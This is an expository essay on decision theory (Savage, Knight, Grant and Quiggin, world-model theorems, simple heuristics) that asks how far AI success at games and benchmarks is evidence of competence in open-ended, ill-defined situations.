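# Does superhuman performance in small worlds tell us anything about open-ended competence?

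## Small worlds, large worlds and uncertainty

In decision theory, a small world is a decision problem with a fixed set of possible states, actions and consequences. Board games are small worlds, and so are most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to measure artificial intelligence (AI). AI programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and they have outscored people on many benchmarks. In a large world, nobody can list in advance all the states, actions and consequences that matter. Most human affairs are large worlds. For example, a company that enters a new market cannot list everything that might happen to it, and it may have to decide along the way what would count as success.

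Forecasts of AI depend partly on how far success in small worlds is evidence of competence in large ones, because so much of what we know about AI progress comes from small worlds, where performance is easy to score. If systems that do well in small worlds also tend to do well in large ones, a run of record results on games and tests is a reason to expect, fairly soon, AI that can manage a business or direct a research program. Otherwise, those results support a much narrower forecast. Judgments about control rely on a similar inference, because developers often use closed test environments to check whether people can direct, correct or stop a system, and then release it into settings that no test designer created.

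### States, consequences and acts

The term "small world" comes from the statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage wanted a theory of consistent choice for a person who is unsure of the facts. In this theory, the world is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is a description of that world that omits nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

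Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or throw it away.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Omelet of six eggs | No omelet; five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Omelet of six eggs; a saucer to wash | Omelet of five eggs; a saucer to wash |
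| Throw it away | Omelet of five eggs; one good egg wasted | Omelet of five eggs |

If the cook's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency (she never, for instance, prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*), then she chooses as if she had a probability P for each state and a number U, the utility, for each consequence, and picked the act *f* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*f*) = P(good) × U(*f*(good)) + P(rotten) × U(*f*(rotten))

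Suppose, for illustration, that a six-egg omelet is worth 10 to her, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0, and that having to wash a saucer lowers the value by 1. If the egg is rotten with probability *p*, breaking it into the bowl is worth 10 − 10*p*, using the saucer 9 − 2*p*, and throwing the egg away 8. She should use the bowl if *p* is below 1/8, use the saucer if *p* is between 1/8 and 1/2, and throw the egg away if *p* is above 1/2.

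Savage's scheme covers more than the table suggests. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage would split the two states into four: the egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg would or would not spoil the rest. When one decision leads to another, he treated the sequence as a single choice of policy, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out bad. Carried far enough, this reduces all of a person's decisions to a single choice of how to live.

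Savage summed up this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its extreme, the first proverb means comparing every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in every detail, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it. He still kept the principle as his subject. On his account, a person who crosses her bridges as she comes to them is isolating problems small enough for her to apply the first proverb to them. He could give no general rule for isolating such problems and suspected that it depends on judgment and experience. Later writers have tried to say when a small model is good enough.

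Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regarded expected utility analysis as argument by analogy. The analyst compares a decision to the position of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be a good one. Forecasts that start from AI's record at games also rest on an analogy, which must likewise be defended case by case.

### Grand worlds, large worlds and uncertainty

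Three ideas about what lies beyond a small world are easily confused. One is the grand world, Savage's name for the ideal description that includes every relevant detail. His most extreme example of a world was the entire past, present and future history of the universe, although he doubted that anyone could make that idea precise and said he discussed the grand situation "tongue in cheek". A small world leaves out some of the distinctions in a larger one. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg, she has two states to consider, and each covers 2,048 states of the dozen.

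Consequences lose detail in the same way. Savage imagined a man called Jones deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a convertible. Jones may treat enjoying the car as certain, but his enjoyment depends on whether he gets his long vacation somewhere warm and whether anyone in his family falls ill. A consequence that seems definite in the small world is an act with uncertain results in the grand world. But the grand world is still closed, because it already contains every state.

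In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) characterizes a large world as one in which people have to revise their list of possible states as they go along. Physics is one of his examples, since nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to the speed of light do not simply add up. On his reading, Savage's decision theory assumes that a person has already imagined every course that future evidence might take, asked herself what she would believe at the end of each, and adjusted her answers until they were consistent. Those beliefs then all follow from one starting set of probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the rule only keeps track of judgments she has already made. In a large world she cannot finish this exercise, and an event she never considered, such as the credit crunch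 of 2007–2008, may give her good reason to revise her beliefs in a way that Bayes' rule does not describe.

Decades before either of them, the economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, made a different distinction, between kinds of probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of a fair die. An insurer can count how many buildings of a certain type burn down in a year. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unusual for there to be similar cases to count. Knight called the measurable cases risk and the manufacturer's case uncertainty, and he treated the difference as one of degree. He also thought the distinction matters to those who can pool many cases, as insurers do, but not to someone facing a single isolated decision, who has to act on her best estimate either way.

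In Knight's terms, a benchmark score is a statistical probability, because it measures how often a system succeeds on a group of similar tasks. It supports fairly firm predictions about further tasks from the same group. Anyone who uses it to predict performance on a task outside the group is making an estimate, like the manufacturer's, with no record of how often such estimates have been wrong.

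In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2019) treats situations of risk and small worlds as identical. But they can differ, because a person can know every possible outcome without knowing the probabilities. Binmore describes Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone who bets on a color knows all the states and payoffs but has no objective probability for black. The urn is a very small world, but it still involves uncertainty in the weaker sense.

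How well Savage's framework handles uncertainty depends on what a person does not know. She may not know the probabilities, as with the urn. Savage's remedy is to use her own degrees of belief, but in many experiments people have not behaved as his theory requires. They usually prefer a bet on red, which has a known chance of one in three, to a bet on black. She may instead not know what an act would lead to, like the cook who cannot say whether one bad egg spoils the rest. She can deal with this by adding states, provided that she can name the possible answers. Finally, her list of states may be incomplete, and the framework has no ready way to fix that. She can add a catch-all state called "something else", but she must assign a consequence to every act in every state, and she has no idea what the consequences would be in this one. Knight left room for this stronger uncertainty when he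 mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them can hardly be called a mistake of judgment.

### The disputed case of chess

Writers on small worlds disagree about whether chess is one. Savage wrote that people can neither plan a picnic nor play a game of chess by the look-before-you-leap principle. Binmore holds that a game is a small world almost by definition. Gigerenzer says chess is not one, because it has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and no person or machine can survey them all. He excludes the picnic for a different reason, which is that the planner does not know what states are possible or how unexpected events might change the consequences.

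In a clause that Gigerenzer's quotation omits, Savage added that the principle fails for picnics and chess even after one has cut the states and acts down "to the narrowest reasonable limits". The obstacle he had in mind was therefore the labor of planning, which would remain even if every possible mishap at the picnic were listed. In an earlier footnote he observed that the perfectly logical person of his theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a mechanical procedure could settle. This applies to chess, though Savage did not say so. Modern rules bring every game to an end, so a finite calculation would settle whether White can force a win, and Savage's ideal person would already know the answer.

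Binmore and Gigerenzer disagree about what it means to know the set of states. Binmore points out that the rules of chess fix that set completely, and Gigerenzer points out that no player can examine every state in it. Both facts matter for AI, and dividing worlds into three kinds takes account of both.

| Kind of problem | Examples | What the decision-maker lacks | What more computing power can do |
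|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable small world | The omelet, tic-tac-toe | At most, the probabilities | Find the best act |
| Intractable small world | Chess, Go, the shortest tour of 50 cities | Time to compare all the options | Find better acts, with no guarantee of the best |
| Ill-defined situation | A picnic, the enlargement of a factory | Part of the list, or a settled standard of success | Help as far as the list and the standard are sound |

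Here, a problem is intractable if it is well defined but too big for any feasible computation to find the best answer with certainty. Computer scientists use the word more strictly, for a family of problems that no efficient algorithm solves. Ordinary chess, played on 64 squares, is a single finite problem, so the stricter sense doesn't apply to it.

An intractable small world differs from an ill-defined situation because possible solutions can still be compared. Gigerenzer gives the example of a presidential candidate who wants the shortest tour of the 50 largest American cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² routes, too many to check. She can still find a useful one with a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the information, such as always going next to the nearest unvisited city. She can also compare any two routes by adding up the miles. In chess, the rules determine who has won,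 so a programmer can let a machine play millions of games and keep the changes that make it win more often. The manufacturer with the factory has no such score to practice against and may never find out whether a different decision would have been better.

Chess programs, too, cross bridges as they come to them instead of fully looking before they leap. They typically examine some of the possible continuations from the position on the board, choose a move, and search again after the reply. Their victories over human champions therefore prove that a machine can beat people at a problem without surveying it completely. This removes one reason for thinking that machines must fail outside solvable problems, but not the other, which is that nobody has supplied the rules or the scoring in an ill-defined situation.

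Most benchmarks are small worlds, like games. Their tasks may come from large worlds such as office work or scientific research, but the people who write the benchmark choose the materials, the permitted actions and the marking scheme.

### Size relative to the agent

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) defines the size of a world relative to the agent's cognitive ability, so a problem that is too big for one agent may be small for another. In Leung's model, a person repeatedly guesses which of N possible states is the true one and receives a noisy signal after each guess. Her memory can take only M different settings, so she cannot keep an exact tally of the evidence. N represents the complexity of the world and M her cognitive ability, and the world is small if N/M is small.

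Leung compares the limited person with a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who would eventually learn the true state, and proves that for a fixed problem the person's shortfall goes to zero as M grows. The shortfall is less than K*r*^⌊(M−1)/N⌋, where K and *r* are constants for the problem, *r* is less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the proof, each state gets its own branch of memory, about M/N steps long. A signal in favor of a state moves the person one step out along that state's branch, and contrary signals sometimes move her back. Longer branches hold more evidence, so a few misleading signals do less harm.

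In a big world, ignoring some possibilities altogether can improve accuracy. Suppose there are three equally likely states, a person has three memory settings, and each signal is twice as likely under the state it favors as under either of the others. If she believes the latest signal, she is right 50 percent of the time by Leung's formulas. If she ignores one state and uses all her memory to tell the other two apart, she can get arbitrarily close to 53 percent, even though she is always wrong when the ignored state is the true one. The advantage disappears once signals are three times as likely under the state they favor.

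Leung's theorems are about learning with limited memory, and games such as chess also require search, but the idea that a problem's size depends on who is solving it still applies. Tic-tac-toe is a puzzle for a small child but a solved problem for an adult. Some problems that are too big for current AI systems may likewise be small for a stronger one, and forecasts should allow for that.

Some worlds may stay large even as the agent improves, because they grow along with it. Leung shows that if N grows at least as fast as M, and no vanishingly small share of the states keeps a lasting share of the probability, then under some further conditions the person's performance eventually becomes as bad as it can be, however able she is in absolute terms. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a conjecture with the same structure, Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis. They suggest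 that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and that the world becomes more complex as more computing power becomes available. Markets are a plausible example, because a trader's rivals buy faster computers too, but the general claim remains a hypothesis.

An agent is also part of the world it has to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it, but an agent inside its environment would also have to model itself, and that model would be as big as the whole agent. More ability does not help, since a bigger agent has a bigger self to model. The agent must therefore use a simplified model, and the real world may not be among the hypotheses it considers.

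Leung also assumes that the list of possible states is finite and complete from the start, and that agents receive endless signals about a truth that never changes. A decision as unusual as the manufacturer's meets neither condition. More capable agents may still do better in ill-defined situations. People extend their lists of possibilities all the time, as the history of physics shows, and a more capable system might be better at this than they are, but the theorems give no reason to expect it. Experiments are needed to test whether complex algorithms lose their advantage in such conditions, as the stable-world principle implies.

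### What a result can be evidence about

Open-ended competence is the ability to reach goals when nobody has fixed the states, actions, consequences or standard of success in advance. It includes noticing that one's list of possibilities is incomplete, and acting sensibly before it is complete. It comes in degrees, and an agent may have more of it in one field than in another. The practical way to judge it is to compare the agent with people in the same position, who often do badly themselves. The agent cannot be judged against the best possible choice, because identifying that choice would require a full list of possibilities, which an ill-defined situation does not provide.

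A record in a small world may be evidence about the trained system, the method that produced it, or the pace of progress in the field. People often disagree about such records because one side is thinking of the program and the other of the trend. If a program learns Go and beats the world champion, the win is very weak evidence of that program's open-ended competence, since the program may be unable to play even checkers. A language model, however, is trained on large amounts of text and can attempt many kinds of tasks, so one can test the same system on an unfamiliar task.

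The training method may have wider uses than the Go program it produced. If it can learn Go from only the rules and the final result, it can probably learn other games that provide both. The Go result is only weak evidence about how much the method could achieve where there are no rules to simulate and no agreed winner.

The date of the win at Go is what matters for judging the pace of progress. If informed people expected the win ten years later, they underestimated the money, hardware or ideas in the field, and they have reason to bring their other forecasts forward too, even if the program never does anything else. How far forward depends on whether open-ended competence needs more of the inputs that produced the win or something nobody has found yet, and we can't determine that from the date of the win.

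## When a solution to a small model still holds in the larger world

Decision theorists have studied whether a person who has found the best act in a small world would still choose it if she took account of everything she had left out. This question is narrower than whether skill carries over from small worlds to large ones. For some problems it has a mathematical answer, and the conditions for that answer help to show when success in a closed test is evidence about what happens outside.

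### Savage's worry about refinement

Savage saw that a more detailed description could overturn a conclusion reached in a small world, since even a prize that seems definite, such as a car, is a gamble in the grand world. He called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if a person's preferences in it satisfy all his axioms, so that she chooses as if maximizing expected utility. He called it a microcosm only if the probabilities and utilities behind those choices also match those she holds for the grand world.

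The utilities agree automatically, but the probabilities may not. Suppose a summer is equally likely to be dry or wet, and a convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one. Having no car is worth 0 either way. Jones will value a ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is dry three times as highly as one that wins it if the summer is wet. An observer who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones gives a dry summer a probability of 3/4. In general, if the alternative prize is worth nothing, the probability Q that the observer infers for an event is the true probability P multiplied by a ratio of values:

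Q(dry) = P(dry) × (value of the car if dry) / (average value of the car) = 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4

Jones's bets are consistent, so nothing in his behavior would alert the observer to the mistake. The two probabilities match only if the difference in value between the prizes is the same whatever happens in the small world. A lottery usually meets this condition, because the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he could find no practical test for one, because checking the condition requires knowledge of the grand world. He considered this "ground for caution".

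Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, credit the philosopher James Joyce with the reply that expected utility theory, properly formulated, is partition invariant. It gives the same result however finely one divides the outcomes, as long as the utility of each coarse outcome equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes inside it.

Savage's cook illustrates this. If the sixth egg has a 10 percent chance of being rotten, then on the utilities used earlier, breaking it into the bowl is worth 9, using the saucer 8.8 and throwing it away 8. But "no omelet" might cover two possibilities she has not distinguished: half the time she makes toast, worth 0, and half the time she has to take her guests to a restaurant, worth −10. In the finer table the bowl is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 8.5, so the saucer is the best choice. The coarse table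 would also have led her to the saucer if she had entered "no omelet" at its average value of −5.

So the reply is correct, but it only helps someone whose coarse utilities are already right. She may get them right without listing the finer outcomes. A cook who has ruined many omelets knows roughly how bad ruining one is on average, even if she has never thought about why. In a new situation she has no such experience, and the average depends on outcomes she may not have imagined.

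Coarse and fine descriptions can also give different results because of the rule a person uses to decide. Thoma and Weisberg mainly discuss risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory in which a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In her running example, Buchak squares that chance. A gamble with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 then has a risk-weighted value of (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the two worse outcomes into one, and giving it its own risk-weighted value of 1/4, lowers the gamble's value to 4/9, though only the description has changed.

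Moving from a small model to a larger one can reverse a decision. Thoma and Weisberg consider a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Described this way, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901. But a new millionaire's life may still go well or badly, so they replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. With a fairly narrow curve, the gamble scores about 0.900 and the certain million about 0.887.

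Joyce's reply also assumes that people have fine-grained utilities to average. According to Shafer, people construct both their preferences and the small world in which they form them. If so, there may be no finer values for the coarse ones to match. Thoma and Weisberg mention a similar view held by Edward McClennen, who thought that an agent has to set a horizon somewhere and treat the outcomes there as final. These views make it harder to say that one description gives the correct verdict, but the practical risk remains, because the cook who ends up in a restaurant still suffers a loss that her decision table left out.

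### Grant and Quiggin's conditions

In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2008) worked out conditions under which a person can safely ignore what her model leaves out. They compared her with an imaginary observer who is aware of all the relevant facts of nature, such as whether a severe hurricane hits Galveston, and all her relevant decisions, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She has thought of only some of these. She can safely ignore the rest when the best choice in her restricted model is also part of the best overall plan from the observer's point of view.

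One condition is that utility is multiplicatively separable. Let V be the utility of what her model covers and W the utility of everything else. Total utility U must then have the form

U = V + W + *k*VW

where *k* is a constant and both 1 + *k*V and 1 + *k*W are always positive. V may depend only on events and decisions inside the model, and W only on those outside it. The other condition is that her beliefs are independent, so that the probability of any modeled event together with any unmodeled one is the product of their separate probabilities.

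The proof is short. If *k* is not zero, the formula for U can be rewritten as

1 + *k*U = (1 + *k*V)(1 + *k*W)

Because of independence, the expected value of the right-hand side is the product of the two factors' expected values. Her choice within the model affects only the first factor, and the second is positive. If *k* is positive, the choice with the highest expected V therefore also gives the highest expected U. If *k* is negative, she wants the product to be as small as possible, and the same choice achieves that. If *k* is zero, U is V + W. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the two parts are correlated, so here she needs separability but not independence.

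Suppose act A yields 11 or 1 with equal probability and act B always yields 5. The model leaves out a factor that multiplies every result by 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. These payoffs fit the formula with *k* = 1 if V is the payoff in the model minus 1 and W is the factor minus 1.

| How the factor relates to A's payoff | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves it out | 6 | 5 |
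| The two are independent | 6 | 5 |
| The factor is 0.2 exactly when A would have paid 11 | 2 | 5 |
| The factor is 1.8 exactly when A would have paid 11 | 10 | 5 |

In the third row, A actually pays 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 or 1 × 1.8 = 1.8, for an average of 2. The person's model is correct within its limits, because the factor averages 1 and her odds for A are right. More computing power would not help her, and a stronger reasoner with the same model would choose A more reliably. She needs results from outside the model, where she would see 2.2 and 1.8 instead of 11 and 1.

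The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the small model's solution may still hold when there is a little dependence. Let *q* be the probability that the factor is low when A would have paid 11, and also the probability that it is high when A would have paid 1. The expected value of A is then 10 − 8*q*, and A beats B as long as *q* is below 5/8. Under independence *q* is 1/2, so the margin is fairly small. If B paid only 3, A would stay ahead as long as *q* was below 7/8. A large lead in the small model therefore gives some protection against factors the model omits.

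In an additive problem, dependence between the missing factor and A's payoff doesn't change which option has the higher average. Suppose the missing factor subtracts 8 from both options when A would have paid 11 and adds 8 to both when A would have paid 1. A then pays 3 or 9, which still averages 6, and B pays −3 or 13, which still averages 5.

Separability is harder to satisfy than the formula may suggest, because it rules out side effects. If choosing A always made the factor 0.2, A's value would fall to 1.2, and W would depend on a choice inside the model. A firm that leaves its competitors out of a pricing model has this problem if its own price cut leads them to cut theirs.

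Grant and Quiggin give a common case that satisfies separability. The results are amounts of money that add up, and the person has constant absolute risk aversion, which means her willingness to accept a given gamble does not depend on how rich she is. Here *k* is −1. She can choose her investments without thinking about her other income if the two are independent. They are not independent if she buys shares in her own employer, because she could lose her job just when the shares fall.

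The same result applies to a person who becomes aware of new possibilities over time. If the conditions hold at each stage, she will never wish she had chosen differently, except because she learned how events turned out. An adviser who told her about further possibilities would only give her more to calculate, whereas if the conditions fail, the adviser may help her a lot.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and the person cannot easily check them because independence is a relation between her model and things it leaves out. In their framework, she cannot know for certain that she is unaware of anything and can only infer from past surprises that her model is probably incomplete. They suggest supplementing expected utility with heuristics drawn from experience, such as the precautionary principle. A heuristic may take loose account of many considerations, while a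 formal analysis needs a probability for every state and in practice covers only a few propositions.

They also cite Bordley and Hazen, who argued earlier that when similar conditions fail, a person's preferences within the small model may not fit expected utility at all. Someone who has often seen A disappoint may choose B but describe the problem only in terms of 11, 1 and 5. Her choice is a mistake by the standards of the small model, though she would do better than a person who calculated correctly and chose A.

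### Learning without a full list of categories

An agent with an incomplete model could try to learn what is missing. Richard Price, who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, imagined a person just brought into the world who watches the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. *Large Worlds*, a chapter of Huttegger's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), uses this example to show how much ordinary theories of learning presuppose. In fictitious play, a player needs a list of states, acts and outcomes so that she can respond to how often opponents have made each move. A reinforcement learner, who repeats acts that have led to good outcomes, doesn't need the list of states but still needs the acts and outcomes.

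Some methods of learning do not require a list of categories in advance. Zabell (1991) describes a theory of random partitions, in which a learner sorts observations into kinds as they appear. In one version, sometimes called the Chinese restaurant process, a birdwatcher who has seen *n* birds assigns a probability of *m*/(*n* + *θ*) to the next bird being of a species she has seen *m* times, and *θ*/(*n* + *θ*) to its being of a new species. The constant *θ* reflects how readily she expects new species. If *θ* is 1 and five of her first nine birds were sparrows, the probability that the next bird is a sparrow is 1/2, and the probability that it is a new species is 1/10.

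The birdwatcher doesn't have to name the new species in advance, but "a new species" is still a catch-all state with unknown consequences. The method also assumes that the order of her observations carries no information, which is false if the bird population is changing.

Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, argues that Bayesian methods have a place in large worlds because a person can always apply them to the information she has. He adds that this does not show that a learning rule is rational in a larger context. A proof that a rule makes the best use of its inputs has the same limitation as a proof that A beats B in the small model, because neither shows how the inputs relate to everything else.

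### The world-model theorem

Success at a wide range of goals may be better evidence that an agent has understood its environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. Their environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A world model is an approximation of all these probabilities.

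The theorem has several assumptions about the environment:

- the agent always observes the full state
- the probabilities never change
- there are at least two actions
- every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is irreversible

The agent receives goals made up of steps to complete in order, possibly with alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues show that one can then work out each probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

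√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a certain jammed door 30 percent of the time, and the robot will push it ten times. If the choice is between "at most two successes" and "more than two", the robot should choose the second, which has a 62 percent chance. If it is between "at most three" and "more than three", the robot should choose the first, which has a 65 percent chance. We can infer from this switch that three successes is the typical number, and therefore that P is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the δ in the formula allows for this.

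The bound becomes tighter as goals get longer. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the transition's probability is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 51 is about 0.0067, several times larger than the probability. An agent can therefore pass a demanding set of tests without learning about rare transitions, including ones that would be disastrous.

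No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal at one-step goals, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, their agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard of competence. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem suggests. This makes it more plausible that the theorem applies to imperfect agents, at least in simple environments.

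Savage's theory can also be used to infer a person's beliefs from her choices, but those beliefs may be false because Savage assumed only that the person is consistent. Richens and colleagues can recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds. They claim only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses its world model to plan.

According to the theorem, broad competence implies knowledge of the environment. A program that has only played chess to win has not demonstrated competence at many goals, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned. Success at a varied set of multi-step tasks in one environment is much stronger evidence of such knowledge, and the set may not have to be very large, since the proof uses only *n* goals of a simple kind for each probability.

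That knowledge may not extend to a different environment. An agent may know that two gauges on a machine always move together without knowing which one drives the other. This is enough to pursue new goals with the same machine, but not to predict what will happen after an engineer disconnects one gauge. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

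*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random if δ is below 1/2; with a higher δ, it could toss a coin between the two alternatives and reveal nothing. For agents that do not randomize, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

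The theorem also holds if the agent sees the state only partly, or even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. The agent also has unlimited time, so it needs the right odds only for its first action and can then do as well as possible by moving at random. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if slowness were penalized. The extension therefore brings the theorem only slightly closer to ordinary partial knowledge, and the list of states is still finite and complete.

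Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with this kind of guarantee are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan far ahead with them. Elsewhere an agent has to learn while it acts, and can learn only as fast as its environment responds. The theorem compares an agent with the best possible one, so this limits what can be guaranteed about AI more than what AI can do. People manage companies without coming close to that standard, and an AI system could manage them better and still fall far short of it.

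### From choices to competence

Grant and Quiggin's theorem is about one person's choice among acts. It applies directly to a manager choosing between two AI systems by their test scores. Applying it to the systems' competence is an analogy, in which a system's way of working corresponds to act A and its test score to A's value in the model. The analogy is imperfect because an act is fixed, while a competent agent may notice that its usual approach has stopped working and change it. So if the theorem's conditions fail, that is a reason to discount a test result, but it does not prove that the system will do badly.

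A trading program might make large profits in a simulation that is based on past prices and assumes there is always a buyer for whatever the program sells. If the program earns most of those profits in periods of turmoil, and buyers disappear in the same periods, it is in the same position as act A in the third row of the table. If its own sales would push prices down, separability also fails. A rival program with a lower score might do better in the real market, and more practice in the simulation would not reveal this.

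Even when both conditions hold, they preserve only the order of the options. If the missing factor were 0.02 or 0.18 and independent of everything else, A would still beat B, but by 0.6 to 0.5. Similarly, a test may rank two systems correctly when neither is good enough to be useful.

Chess meets the conditions almost perfectly, since nothing away from the board affects which move is best. A program's chess results are therefore very reliable evidence of how well it plays chess. For the same reason, the program has never had to deal with a factor missing from its model, so we can learn little from its victories about how it would handle one.

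A test is better evidence about a larger setting if its scores reflect what the outcomes are worth there and the system has to pursue many different multi-step goals under the same dynamics. The factors the test omits should also be unrelated to whatever makes the system succeed, and the test should score every important effect of the system's actions. Developers can check some of this by adding an omitted factor to the test, such as a shortage of buyers in the trading simulation, and seeing whether the ranking of the systems changes, but they can only add factors they have thought of.

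## Prediction studies: simple rules, complex models and AI forecasters

Psychologists and economists have compared simple rules with complex methods at predicting real outcomes, such as share returns and flu cases, and the simple rules have won surprisingly often. Gigerenzer generalizes from such results in what he calls the stable-world principle. He argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, however much or little data there is. If he is right, situations like chess and Go favor machines most, and the machines' advantage over people should shrink or disappear elsewhere.

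### Why ignoring information can help

A method can fit past data almost perfectly and still predict badly, because it has learned accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. They explain it by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's bias is the gap between the truth and its average answer across many different samples of the same size. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

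Suppose a chain opens a new shop and the manager wants to estimate its average daily sales. She could assume that it will sell as much as the chain's average shop. If that guess is off by $1,000 a day, its squared bias is 1 (with sales measured in thousands of dollars), and its variance is 0 because it ignores the new shop's sales. Or she could average the new shop's sales over its first *n* days, which has no bias but a variance of, say, 12/*n*. Leaving noise aside, the shop's own average has an expected squared error of 2 after six days, twice that of the chain's figure. The two errors are equal after 12 days, and after 24 days the error of the shop's own average is 0.5.

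Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), illustrate the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on the other days. They also invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true shape.

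Old data can make forecasts worse if the world is changing. Suppose the new shop's expected sales rise by $200 a day. An average of the last *n* days then lags behind the next day's expected sales by 0.2 × (*n* + 1)/2 thousand dollars. If the manager averages all 24 days, her error is 2.5² + 12/24 = 6.75. If she uses only the last eight, it falls to 0.9² + 12/8 = 2.31. If sales had been steady, including the other 16 days would have cut her error by two-thirds.

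### Cities, portfolios and flu

Take-the-best is a heuristic for deciding which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The user goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, starting with the one that has most often pointed to the right answer, and stops at the first cue on which the two differ. If the first difference is that only one city has a team in the top soccer league, she picks that city and ignores the remaining cues.

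Gigerenzer and Brighton review tests of the take-the-best rule on 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression, which gives every cue its own weight, fitted the first half better than take-the-best did but predicted the second half worse. It also predicted worse than tallying, which counts the cues for each side without weighting them. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

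Take-the-best also beat several machine-learning methods on the city problem. Chater and colleagues first found that it matched or beat its rivals when the methods trained on up to 40 percent of the cities, but lost when they trained on more. Brighton noticed that the test had included the training cities, which favored methods that overfit. When he tested the methods only on cities they hadn't trained on, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

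Take-the-best seems to succeed because it ignores how the cues depend on one another. A variant that took these dependencies into account did no better than the machine-learning methods. But ignoring them can also make predictions worse. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, the variant predicted better than take-the-best, even though take-the-best had no bias there.

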